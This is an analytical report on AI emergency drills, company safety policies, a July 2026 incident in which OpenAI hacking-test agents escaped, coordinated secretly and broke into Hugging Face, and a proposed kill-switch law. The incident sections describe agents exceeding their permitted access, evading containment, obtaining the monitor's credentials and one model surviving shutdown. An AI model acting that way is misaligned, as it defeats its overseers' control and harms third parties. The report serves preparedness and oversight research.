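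Players in Europe wanted governments to build their own capacity to evaluate models and to use public funding and procurement as leverage to get information from developers. They found that specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence. International negotiation was too slow to help during the crisis. The players also debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries.

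### An AI-made virus

The Viral Uplift scenario begins with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten runs with 119 officials, analysts and other specialists.

The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This brings in detection, which matters less in Robot Insurgency because an attack that kills 26 people is hard to miss. A new virus can spread for weeks before a laboratory identifies it, and Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both began after the virus had been identified.

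The players' advice again depended partly on thresholds. Shenk and colleagues pair escalation thresholds with deterrence, so the question was at least partly when a country should act against another state or group. That differs from when an official must alert a minister. A government needs answers to both questions, but the Viral Uplift runs should not count as ten more pieces of evidence for the European finding. Players also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, which would affect whom officials notify first.

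### Who played, and who chose the findings

Current or former officials made up 17 of the 50 players across four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, and 11 of them were in the fourth run, which had no other players. There were 2 officials among the 14 players in the first run, 3 among 13 in the second and 1 among 12 in the third. The other players in those three runs were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and nine of the analysts in the third run were junior.

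Analysts can notice a missing plan as well as anyone, and they may know more about AI. But they are less reliable guides to what a cabinet would do, because they have not had to tell a president that the evidence is weak or take responsibility for a shutdown. Smith and colleagues report that attribution came up in every run, so it came up in the officials' run too. When they report that a topic such as public messaging came up in two runs, readers cannot tell whether the officials' run was one of them.

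Four runs are also few. If a topic comes up in all four, and the runs are independent, the share of all such groups that would raise it could still be as low as

$$0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$$

at the usual 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is greater, because every group received much the same briefing, and RAND made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion. A change of that sort is sensible when the aim is to find good questions. It makes agreement between groups less impressive, since the organisers had learned which details would start an argument.

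RAND's researchers also wrote the scenarios, and RAND analysts who watched the games decided which issues mattered most. This was probably the only practical way to summarise hours of conversation, but another team might have chosen different issues. The funders of the Robot Insurgency work included Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both of whom also support efforts to reduce risks from AI. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings.

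Lawson goes further, arguing that cybersecurity policy has followed the same pattern for thirty years: experts treat a catastrophe as inevitable, expect the public to panic, and use the imagined aftermath to push the government to act. His example is another RAND exercise, from the 1990s, in which Iran carried out devastating cyberattacks. He writes that in the current war with Iran, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. He mainly criticizes AI companies that rehearse disasters while lobbying Congress, and he accepts that planning for an uncertain future is important.

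The criticism is right that a vivid scenario in which rogue agents take over factories is no evidence that they will. In the 1995 series, Molander and colleagues noticed that the more time people spent on the subject, the more hard problems without solutions they saw. The players may have been learning, or the scenario may have been frightening them, and the exercise gave no way to tell which. Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness", which is a more defensible aim. The lack of a list of machines to switch off is a real gap whether the attacker is an AI, a government or a criminal gang.

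### From a missing plan to a tested one

The players named many things they lacked. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five playbooks, from secure communications to rules of engagement for fighting an AI agent. But players could ask for a capability without giving anything up, so the lists are a poor guide to spending. Organisers could give players a fixed budget and see which items they choose. They could also ask which items would have changed a decision made in the game.

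RAND's plans for later runs would help with this. It may give players better-protected infrastructure, or the means to trace the attack quickly, and see how much difference that makes. It may also ask players to criticise a finished playbook. That would improve the playbook, much as CISA's second exercise was meant to improve its draft, but only a drill could test whether officials can follow it.

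None of RAND's published runs included a control group. CSIS, another Washington research organisation, faced the same limitation in three wargames of its own. Its team wanted to run more games that varied the death toll, the certainty about the attacker and the attacker's strength one at a time, according to the text that The Republic of Agora (2025) reproduces. RAND could test the value of a trigger in the same way. Every group would play the FlowGPT scenario, but half would also receive a one-page rule on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. A notetaker would record how many minutes each group took to give its first instruction.

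Suppose that the rule saves 20 minutes on average and that times within each set of groups typically vary by 20 minutes (both invented figures). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

$$16 \times \left(\frac{20}{20}\right)^2 = 16$$

groups of each kind, or 32 two-hour sessions. An organisation that has run hundreds of games could manage that. If the rule saved only 10 minutes, it would need 128 sessions, and a smaller effect would soon be out of reach. The organisers would also have to check what each group decided, because a trigger that produces a bad order 20 minutes sooner is no improvement.

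## Drills inside AI companies: what is promised and what is known

In RAND's games, officials relied on the developer of an AI model to explain what it could do and to help cut off criminals who were misusing it. In a real crisis, the developer's staff might well be the first to notice and the first able to act, so it matters whether they have practised. OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), once promised in writing to rehearse emergencies. OpenAI downgraded its promise in April 2025, and by July 2026 Anthropic's main safety policy no longer included one. OpenAI says it still holds exercises and Anthropic may too, but very little about them is public.

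### OpenAI: from yearly drills to red-teaming

OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, in December 2023. The framework made an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, responsible for calling safety drills and recommended at least one a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" by letting staff work out and practise default responses to foreseeable emergencies. OpenAI also wanted to test those responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". This aim was candid, because a company's escalation procedure is especially likely to stall when someone has to stop a profitable product.

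OpenAI's promise of yearly drills had two weaknesses. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group could only recommend a drill. OpenAI's leaders made the final decision, subject to the board, so the people whose decisions most needed testing could decline the test. Yearly drills are also too rare to show that a procedure is reliable. The first version lasted just under 16 months, so a single drill would have met the minimum. By the formula for straight passes, one perfect drill would rule out only failure rates above 95%.

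The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "Deprioritize safety drills" in its list of changes. The company explained that it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards (having people attack them to find weaknesses) and assessing how well they work. The sections on governance and decision-making no longer mention drills.

OpenAI's reason has some merit, because the result of a yearly drill soon goes out of date and continuous testing avoids that problem. But red-teamers often test whether a model refuses a dangerous request or whether a filter catches it. Like a model evaluation, that kind of test doesn't measure how staff respond to the alert. A red team can test the staff as well if it attacks without warning the responders, as Google's does. OpenAI lost little by giving up drills if its red team works like that, but if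 the team attacks only the model and its filters, then the drills tested the staff's response and the red-teaming does not.

OpenAI kept its emergency process, the fast track. When a danger develops quickly, the Safety Advisory Group can handle a report urgently while its chair arranges an immediate response with the company's leaders. The leaders can also act without the group, which is sensible because waiting for it could delay a shutdown.

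OpenAI changed the wording of the fast track in two places. In 2023, the Preparedness team, which studied these risks, could request it for a "severe risk". In 2025, "we" can request it for a "risk of severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new wording is clearer about how severe the danger must be, but it no longer names a team to make the request. An employee who thinks another team will make it may wait, as the teams evacuating Fukushima's hospitals did. OpenAI could check for this problem in an afternoon by asking ten employees who would make the request and how they would reach the group's chair on a Sunday.

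OpenAI has since written more about incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws, has a section on critical safety incidents that covers detection, triage, response and external reporting. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. The new version would be an obvious place to restore the drills.

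### Anthropic: three scenarios and a missing clause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was more specific about what to rehearse. Anthropic promised to write procedures for incidents and to "run exercises to ensure our readiness". It gave three examples of incidents, which would test quite different parts of an escalation procedure, but did not say what kind of exercises it would run or how often.

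One scenario was pausing training when a model reaches a capability threshold. This is unlikely to require an overnight response. The evaluation result has to reach the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The hard step is deciding whether to pause, since a pause delays a product while competitors carry on. A tabletop exercise could show whether the two executives agree on which result would oblige them to stop. Engineers could also practise by stopping and restarting a small training run. Neither exercise would recreate the pressure of stopping the company's most important run.

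Another was a security incident involving a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for decoys, including fake model weights, to detect intruders. Decoys would suit a no-notice drill, because a colleague could copy the fake weights on a random night and time how long the incident lead takes to respond.

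The company could work out how fast that response has to be. If the weights take up $S$ megabytes and a thief can send out $r$ megabytes a second, the theft takes

$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

seconds. For weights of 2 million megabytes (an invented figure), a connection of 200 megabytes a second gives the company 10,000 seconds, or almost 2.8 hours. At 2,000 megabytes a second it has about 17 minutes. The half hour that American nuclear plants have to classify an emergency and notify the authorities would be fast enough in the first case and too slow in the second. Limiting the speed of outgoing connections could therefore help as much as training the staff, and a timed drill would show whether the company needs to do so.

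Anthropic's remaining example was a severe jailbreak, a way around the safeguards of a model already in public use. In its 2024 plans, monitoring software or an outside researcher paid to find flaws would detect the jailbreak, and staff would start work on a patch. If they could not patch it immediately, they could adjust the model's instructions in the meantime. Human reviewers would handle difficult cases. By 2025 the policy also allowed for restricting access to a model in an emergency that Anthropic could not otherwise contain.

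Much of this can be done for real. A member of the red team could report a new jailbreak through the channel outside researchers use, without telling the on-call staff that it is a drill, and record when the patch worked. Cutting off every customer would have to be simulated, because some customers may depend on the model for urgent work, but Anthropic could actually cut off one internal product.

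None of the three examples involves an AI system acting on its own, like the agent that made itself an access key in the invented case. The exercises may have covered such an incident, since these were only examples. But a developer is especially exposed to this kind of incident because it runs its newest models before anyone else.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 contains neither the promise of exercises nor the three scenarios. It was still the newest version on the page when Anthropic updated it on 2 December. The changes the company has listed since it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 are narrower, so the clause was probably removed in that rewrite. The changelog entry for the rewrite does not mention exercises and refers readers to a separate summary.

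Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that it could not commit alone to strict safety measures if other developers carried on without them. That argument is much weaker for exercises, which take some staff time but do not require a company to slow its research. Another stated aim, to keep the policy focused on the most central measures, explains the omission better. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with California's AI law and other rules, which covers its response to safety incidents. It may have moved the exercises there or continued them without a public promise. When it introduced that framework, the company praised the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon transparency practices. The policy's changelog does not mention that the promise to hold exercises was removed.

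| Promise | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's drills | At least one a year recommended (2023) | "Deprioritize safety drills" (2025) | Dropped as a commitment |
| OpenAI's fast track | The Preparedness team can request it | "We" can request it | Kept, without a named requester |
| Anthropic's incident procedures | Three scenarios named (2025) | A separate framework covers incidents (2026) | Dropped from the main policy |
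| Anthropic's exercises | Promised, with no frequency (2025) | No mention in the main policy (2026) | Dropped from the main policy |
| Anthropic's outside review | A roughly yearly check of its main procedural promises | The same | Kept, but with no promise of exercises to check |

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also plans to collect logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. These searches should make detection much better, but they will also produce more alerts for someone to classify and act on, which is a reason to run more drills.

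### Why outsiders see a gap

In a July 2025 report on loss of control, RAND found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response and recommended regular training exercises. Without clear thresholds, those exercises are harder to grade. An evaluator can mark a nuclear plant's crew as late because the crew has a fixed trigger and a deadline. OpenAI's fast track applies when a risk "rapidly develops", with no deadline for requesting it. If an engineer in a drill waited until morning to request it, an evaluator would have trouble saying whether the engineer had followed the procedure.

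A drill would be useful even before a company has good escalation triggers. Evaluators could give the same ambiguous alert to five engineers on different nights and see how many escalate it. If two wake the incident lead and three do not, the company needs a clearer rule for when to escalate.

Outside assessments, including the one that gave NVIDIA 75% for escalation procedures, mostly measure what companies write. Such a score would probably fall if a company deleted its promise to hold exercises, even if its staff still held them, and would stay high if the company kept the promise but never held one. OpenAI dropped its commitment to drills but says it still conducts exercises, which shows that a company's written commitments can understate what it does.

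Asking companies about their drills could help, but only if the questions are precise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, surveyed developers about incident response. In its answer, published in the institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI said that it had incident response programmes, was improving its protocols for AI safety incidents, and aimed to respond in a "rapid, coordinated way". Almost any company could give that answer. It would be more useful to ask when the company last paged, without notice, the person who can stop a training run, and how many minutes that person took to reply. These questions would also identify companies that had never tried this, because they would have no date to give.

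The Future of Life Institute also describes an agreement to share information about flaws that could compromise safety or security, attempts to steal or manipulate frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It found the details of how the agreement works unclear. Companies could test this channel by sending marked messages at night, as they could with CISA.

### Rehearsing the aftermath

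Axios reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

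The planning concerned the public and political reaction. According to Curi, it included worst cases but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives expected no regulation to pass at that point, and they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. The planners assumed that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that the company does not treat these as inevitable. This description fits a tabletop exercise and confirms that OpenAI holds exercises of some kind, but it does not show whether staff have practised paging a colleague at night, revoking an agent's access or shutting down a model. Anthropic declined to comment.

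An exercise about the political aftermath of an incident needs different players and measures of success from one about containment. Executives, lobbyists and press officers might practise responding to an angry hearing in Congress, and they would do well if legislators listened to them. A containment exercise would instead have engineers and the incident lead respond to a strange log entry, and its measure of success would be whether the agent stopped. A company could do very well in the political exercise and wrongly believe that it had prepared for a catastrophe, even if it would be very bad at containment.

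Some public communication belongs in a containment exercise, as Hawaii's late correction showed. If an AI company cuts off a model that hospitals use, it has to tell them what has stopped working and when it will return. If an agent has broken into another company's computers, that company needs to know which ones. Organisers can tell these messages apart from political ones by asking who needs the information to prevent harm. A senator drafting a bill can wait until the next day for information that a utility needs within minutes to disconnect a pump.

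Running the two exercises together at least once would be useful, because the press office depends on the engineers for its facts. In one inject, a journalist might call at 4 a.m. to ask whether the company's agent caused a power cut, while the engineers still don't know. The exercise would show whether the press officer admits that the company doesn't know yet or guesses, and whether the calls distract the incident lead from stopping the agent.

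Curi also describes an attack that would make a good scenario. A hacker in China allegedly used tools built on Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help in finding places to sell it. Anthropic would have seen the request about selling data, but perhaps nothing of the break-in. An exercise could give staff only that request and ask them to decide how serious it was and whether to call the banks, the police or the other developers. Many real warnings will probably be this incomplete, and players who hear the whole story at the start learn little about recognising them.

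### What a company could publish

The companies' rules about other safety documents suggest why they might keep exercise results secret. OpenAI's rules allow it to redact or summarise what it publishes about its models to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic lists legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy among its reasons for redacting Risk Reports. Public safety is the strongest of these reasons for keeping drill results secret, because a list of alerts that nobody answered would help a thief. A company may also want to avoid embarrassment, since a published failure would be awkward in a Congressional hearing, especially if its executives are already preparing for one.

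These reasons justify withholding details, but not the whole record. Outsiders would learn much more than they know now from even a short record like the invented one below.

| Item | Invented example | What the company should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Second quarter of 2027 | The exact night |
| Type | Drill, with no notice to on-call staff | Names and phone numbers |
| Links tested | Detect, classify and notify | What sets off the monitor |
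| Times | The incident lead replied in 22 minutes, against a target of 15 | How long a thief would need |
| Faults | Three found, two corrected and retested | The nature of the third until its repair |

Response times are the most sensitive detail. A thief who knew that nobody would respond for 22 minutes could plan around it, so a company might prefer to publish only whether it met its target, or to withhold the times until it had become faster. A delay of a month or two for repairs is reasonable. But if a company may withhold every fault until it is corrected, the worst faults could stay secret for years. Publishing the number of uncorrected faults and the age of the oldest would avoid that without describing any of them.

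Anthropic has published this kind of admission before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of model evaluations three days late and that some of them had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Learning about a late evaluation helps an attacker less than learning about a broken alarm, but the example shows that a company can report its own lapses in detail.

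The Risk Reports would be a good place to record drills, since Anthropic intends them to be candid about its "state of preparedness". The policy also requires the company to keep following the safety measures it describes there or to report noteworthy changes. If a Risk Report described regular drills, Anthropic would have to disclose dropping them, which would protect the drills better than the old clause did.

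Publishing drill results could also encourage companies to run easy drills, as scoring may do at nuclear plants. A company would have less reason to do so if it published the faults it found and corrected instead of a pass rate, although it could still fill the list with trivial faults. An outside observer could judge whether the drill was hard enough. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures, and it could ask the reviewers to choose the night of one drill and watch who answers the page.

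## The OpenAI incident of July 2026 as a real test of escalation

In July 2026 OpenAI had to respond to a real emergency. AI agents that it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but they did not begin the shutdown that ended the test until 19 July. Hugging Face had shut the agents out on its own six days earlier.

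### The timeline and its gaps

The agents were supposed to work separately, but from May they left messages for one another on an internal software server, which OpenAI calls a message board. Most of the times below come from a technical report OpenAI published in August. They are in UTC, which was seven hours ahead of California.

| When | What people did | Link | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
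| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Detect works, notify apparently fails | Whether the team told anyone |
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff trace odd network activity to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop | Detect works, classify or decide fails | The hour, and who else heard |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident and later take the server offline | Act works for that server | Who gave the order |
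| 7 July | The hacking tests restart | Stand down fails | Who approved the restart |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | Act works | When Hugging Face first noticed them |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack to law enforcement and tells the public | Notify works | The date of the report |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | Detect fails, since OpenAI sees no link to its agents | Whether anyone checked the agents |
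| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring software raises an alert | Detect works | When anyone first read it |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test | Decide and act work, late | Who decided, and when |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the test completely and learns from Hugging Face that its agents were probably the attackers | Act and notify work | The hour of the call |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Notify works | Whether and when OpenAI told any authority |
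| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models involved, finding one last version on the 29th | Act works in stages | How that version escaped the first shutdown |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, supports the date when Hugging Face cut the agents off. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so most of the timeline relies on statements by OpenAI and the advisers it hired. There is at least one small discrepancy. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which drew on a talk by OpenAI, put OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July.

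Many of the agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. OpenAI does not describe any decision to stop them that day, so this should not count as part of the response.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the shutdown on 19 July. By the end of June, two groups at OpenAI knew something about the board: the team that saw it in May and the responders who came across it on 27 June. The information was lost between colleagues at least twice, and the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

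If the May team didn't know whom to tell, a tabletop exercise could have exposed this. Organisers would have asked researchers and security staff together who reports an agent that reaches the internet without permission. If the team knew whom to tell but thought the matter too minor, only a drill would have shown it. An organiser could plant a harmless record of such an agent in a researcher's logs and check whether the head of security hears about it by the next day.

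The advice of 27 June is easier to understand because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so on-call staff may have mistaken a real breach for part of the test. NORAD's officers had the opposite problem in 1979, when a test looked like a real attack. A trigger that applies whatever the agents have been asked to do would help in such cases, such as a rule that staff must stop any agent that gets administrator access outside its own test machine. Organisers could check the rule by giving several engineers a mix of alerts from permitted hacking and from a breach, and comparing their decisions.

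On 5 July OpenAI's responders did much better at first. They found the intrusion, took the server offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the server without the flaw they had found, and the tests restarted on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

The stand-down step is meant to establish that the danger is over, but the responders had repaired a fault without establishing this. They could hardly have done so, because they did not know how far the agents had been cooperating. A functional exercise that continued until the restart might have revealed this weakness, especially if the person approving the restart had to state what evidence would show that it was safe. Most exercises end before that decision. OpenAI could also have asked its red team to try to escape from the rebuilt system before the restart.

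Some of the weakness may have been known even earlier. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report about two employees who had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The workers, whom the newspaper did not name, said the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. If that is right, the on-call staff in June may have felt that stopping a test would be unwelcome. OpenAI had planned yearly drills to test responses against this sort of business pressure, but abandoned the plan.

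### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The 19 July alert went off at 5:03 a.m. California time, on a Sunday. Responders began stopping the test at 10:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of one of the machines that the test environment ran on, and created an administrator account. OpenAI does not explain the delay. Staff may have seen the alert at once and spent the morning tracing it, or they may not have seen it until later that morning.

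Testing these explanations would take different exercises. Paging staff without notice early on a Sunday would show how soon somebody answers. To test the tracing, organisers would need to plant an alert that does not identify the experiment behind it, because the real alert concerned unusual use of credentials and responders only later connected it to the hacking test. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on weekends, so weekday drills would not have reproduced the conditions in which OpenAI's responders worked.

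Shutting everything down took even longer. By 23 July OpenAI had stopped the work that used the family of models involved, as far as staff could tell. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. On 29 July staff found another version from the same family still running. A live drill could test this part of the act link with little effort. Engineers would receive an order to stop every copy of a harmless experimental model, and an independent colleague would then search for any they missed.

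### One attack, two investigations

The agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend too. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the break-in was detected by software that uses AI to sort real warnings from routine ones. The company later reconstructed the attack and found that the agents were inside for about two and a half days, with their last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July (quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that its weekend cover had been too slow, although the company does not say how long anyone took to respond.

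Hugging Face also ran into a problem that few planners would have included in a scenario. Its staff first tried to work out what the attackers had done by using leading AI models from commercial providers. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. In a tabletop exercise, a manager could have said that the team would analyse the logs with AI, and everyone would have accepted it. A drill using an old attack log would have revealed the problem in a few minutes.

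*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it called in the police. Its public statement on 16 July described a swarm of autonomous AI agents. OpenAI was running large numbers of agents on a hacking test at the time, but when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, it asked only about its own data. The connection emerged on 20 July, after OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had stolen them, and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own records.

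The agents were still active on OpenAI's network on 17 July, so OpenAI might have stopped them two days sooner if it had suspected its own models that day, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Organisers of a joint exercise could give a developer's security team only another company's public description of an attack, and see whether anyone asks if the attacker might be one of their own models.

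In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the warnings of May, June and early July, which came out in August. Notifying other victims took even longer. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations and was still looking for more, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). A notification drill with one recipient would not have prepared anybody to find and notify so many organisations.

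### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". The company is writing triggers for several kinds of behaviour, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised cooperation between agents. It is also deciding which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These changes directly address the failures of 27 June and 7 July.

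The most specific change is a time limit for responding to alerts. OpenAI now runs software that reads the agents' written reasoning during many tests and pages staff when it finds something dangerous, and the company aims to send the page within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is therefore the default for these alerts, whereas in June the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

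If responders had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have paused the test by about 13:03 UTC, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. But that alert came from ordinary security software, and OpenAI describes the rule only for alerts from the new monitors. Staff also can't pause "the relevant activity" until they know which activity is relevant. OpenAI is building tools to halt whole categories of tests at once, which would allow a quick pause even when the cause is uncertain. It also wants systems that end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

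OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff would still have had to act on the page, and in June the staff who answered an alert let the test continue. OpenAI also used the July records to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour, so they should do well on the same incident, but that is weaker evidence of how they would do on an unfamiliar one.

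The company's August publications describe more red-teaming and automated security tests, but no drills or tabletop exercises for on-call staff. The 30-minute rule would be easy to drill. An organiser could send a realistic severe alert at 5 a.m. on a Sunday and record when the pause takes effect.

### What a real incident can prove

The July incident is better evidence than an exercise in several ways. Nobody told the staff that a scenario had begun, stopping the test had a real downside, and the victim was a separate company with its own investigators. OpenAI's staff also can't explain their response in June by saying they would have taken a real warning more seriously, as people can after missing one in an exercise.

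It is tempting to turn the incident into a failure rate. OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in, and none led to a lasting stop. If each was an independent test of the same procedure with failure rate $p$, the chance of three failures is $p^3$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37.$$

If the three warnings were independent, three failures would put the failure rate at 37% or more, with 95% confidence. But they were not independent, since people who had heard about the first might have acted on the second. The sample is also biased, because the public learned about these warnings as a result of all three failing, and a company that stops its agents on the first night has much less to disclose. The incident shows that the procedure could fail repeatedly, but not how often it works.

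Real incidents also tend to leave a poorer record of what people were thinking than exercises, where evaluators note what each person knew and when. METR could read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, but there is no public record of the reasoning of the engineers who let the test continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains no employee reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the June advice came from an unclear rule, pressure to finish or a reasonable misjudgement, each of which needs a different fix. OpenAI could interview the responders and publish a summary without naming anyone.

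Preparing only for a repeat of the last incident is dangerous. When the server was rebuilt, responders closed the route the agents had used, but the agents found another within about a day of the restart. A company that now rehearses only an escape from a hacking test could make the same mistake on a larger scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later understood it as models pursuing their tasks in unacceptable ways. Some of the other behaviour OpenAI has since found, such as agents posting unwanted material on other people's websites, would not look like an attack, so security staff might reasonably leave it to somebody else.

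Organisers can use the July incident as a first scenario and then change the parts that made it easier to handle. The model that drove the attack was an internal prototype, so OpenAI could switch it off without affecting any customers. An exercise about a model that hospitals rely on would make the decision to switch it off much harder. On 19 July the agents also obtained credentials for the monitoring software that had raised the alarm. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the software, but a drill could assume they did, with the first warning coming from a stranger who calls because their website has stopped working.

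## Orders to shut down an AI system: proposed powers and how they could be rehearsed

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI alone decided when to stop its agents in July 2026. American politicians have since proposed letting the government issue emergency shutdown orders, which are instructions to slow, suspend or stop an AI system, when a company can't or won't act in time. None of these proposals was law in early December. The proposals cover who may give an order in much more detail than whether anyone should practise carrying one out.

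### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would cover companies that let others use an AI system through a hosted service or similar connection, if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut it down completely.

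The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident qualifies if the AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct also qualifies if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

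A company that receives an order must save the model's weights and logs, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force in the meantime, so a mistaken one could last a week before the Secretary had to rule on it. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

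Under the bill, nothing that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts as a covered incident. It is unclear whether the July attack would have qualified, because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke out. Government lawyers could argue that a test is no longer structured once the agents are inside another company's computers. The bill's text is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public about the attack, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. Even so, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack.

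The bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown capability or hold exercises. The only audit it requires comes after a shutdown order. The Secretary could investigate earlier and fine a company that lacked the required ability, but would not have to. CISA could partly fill this gap through the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days. But because of the exclusion for testing, a company would not have to report that a model had sabotaged its own shutdown during a rehearsal, even though this would be about the most important warning a drill could produce.

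Under another clause, a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This would make drills more attractive, because a company that found a broken switch in one could repair it without risking a fine. As worded, though, the clause seems to give the same 30 days to a company whose switch first fails during a real order.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The larger fine, over a whole year, comes to

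$$\$20\text{ million} \times 365 = \$7.3\text{ billion}.$$

If a company takes in more each day from a model than the maximum fine, obeying an order to switch the model off could cost it more than paying. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day and would find the fine ruinous. These figures are revenue, not profit, and the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene. But the fine deters the largest developers least, and their models are probably the most capable.

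### California's order and recommendations

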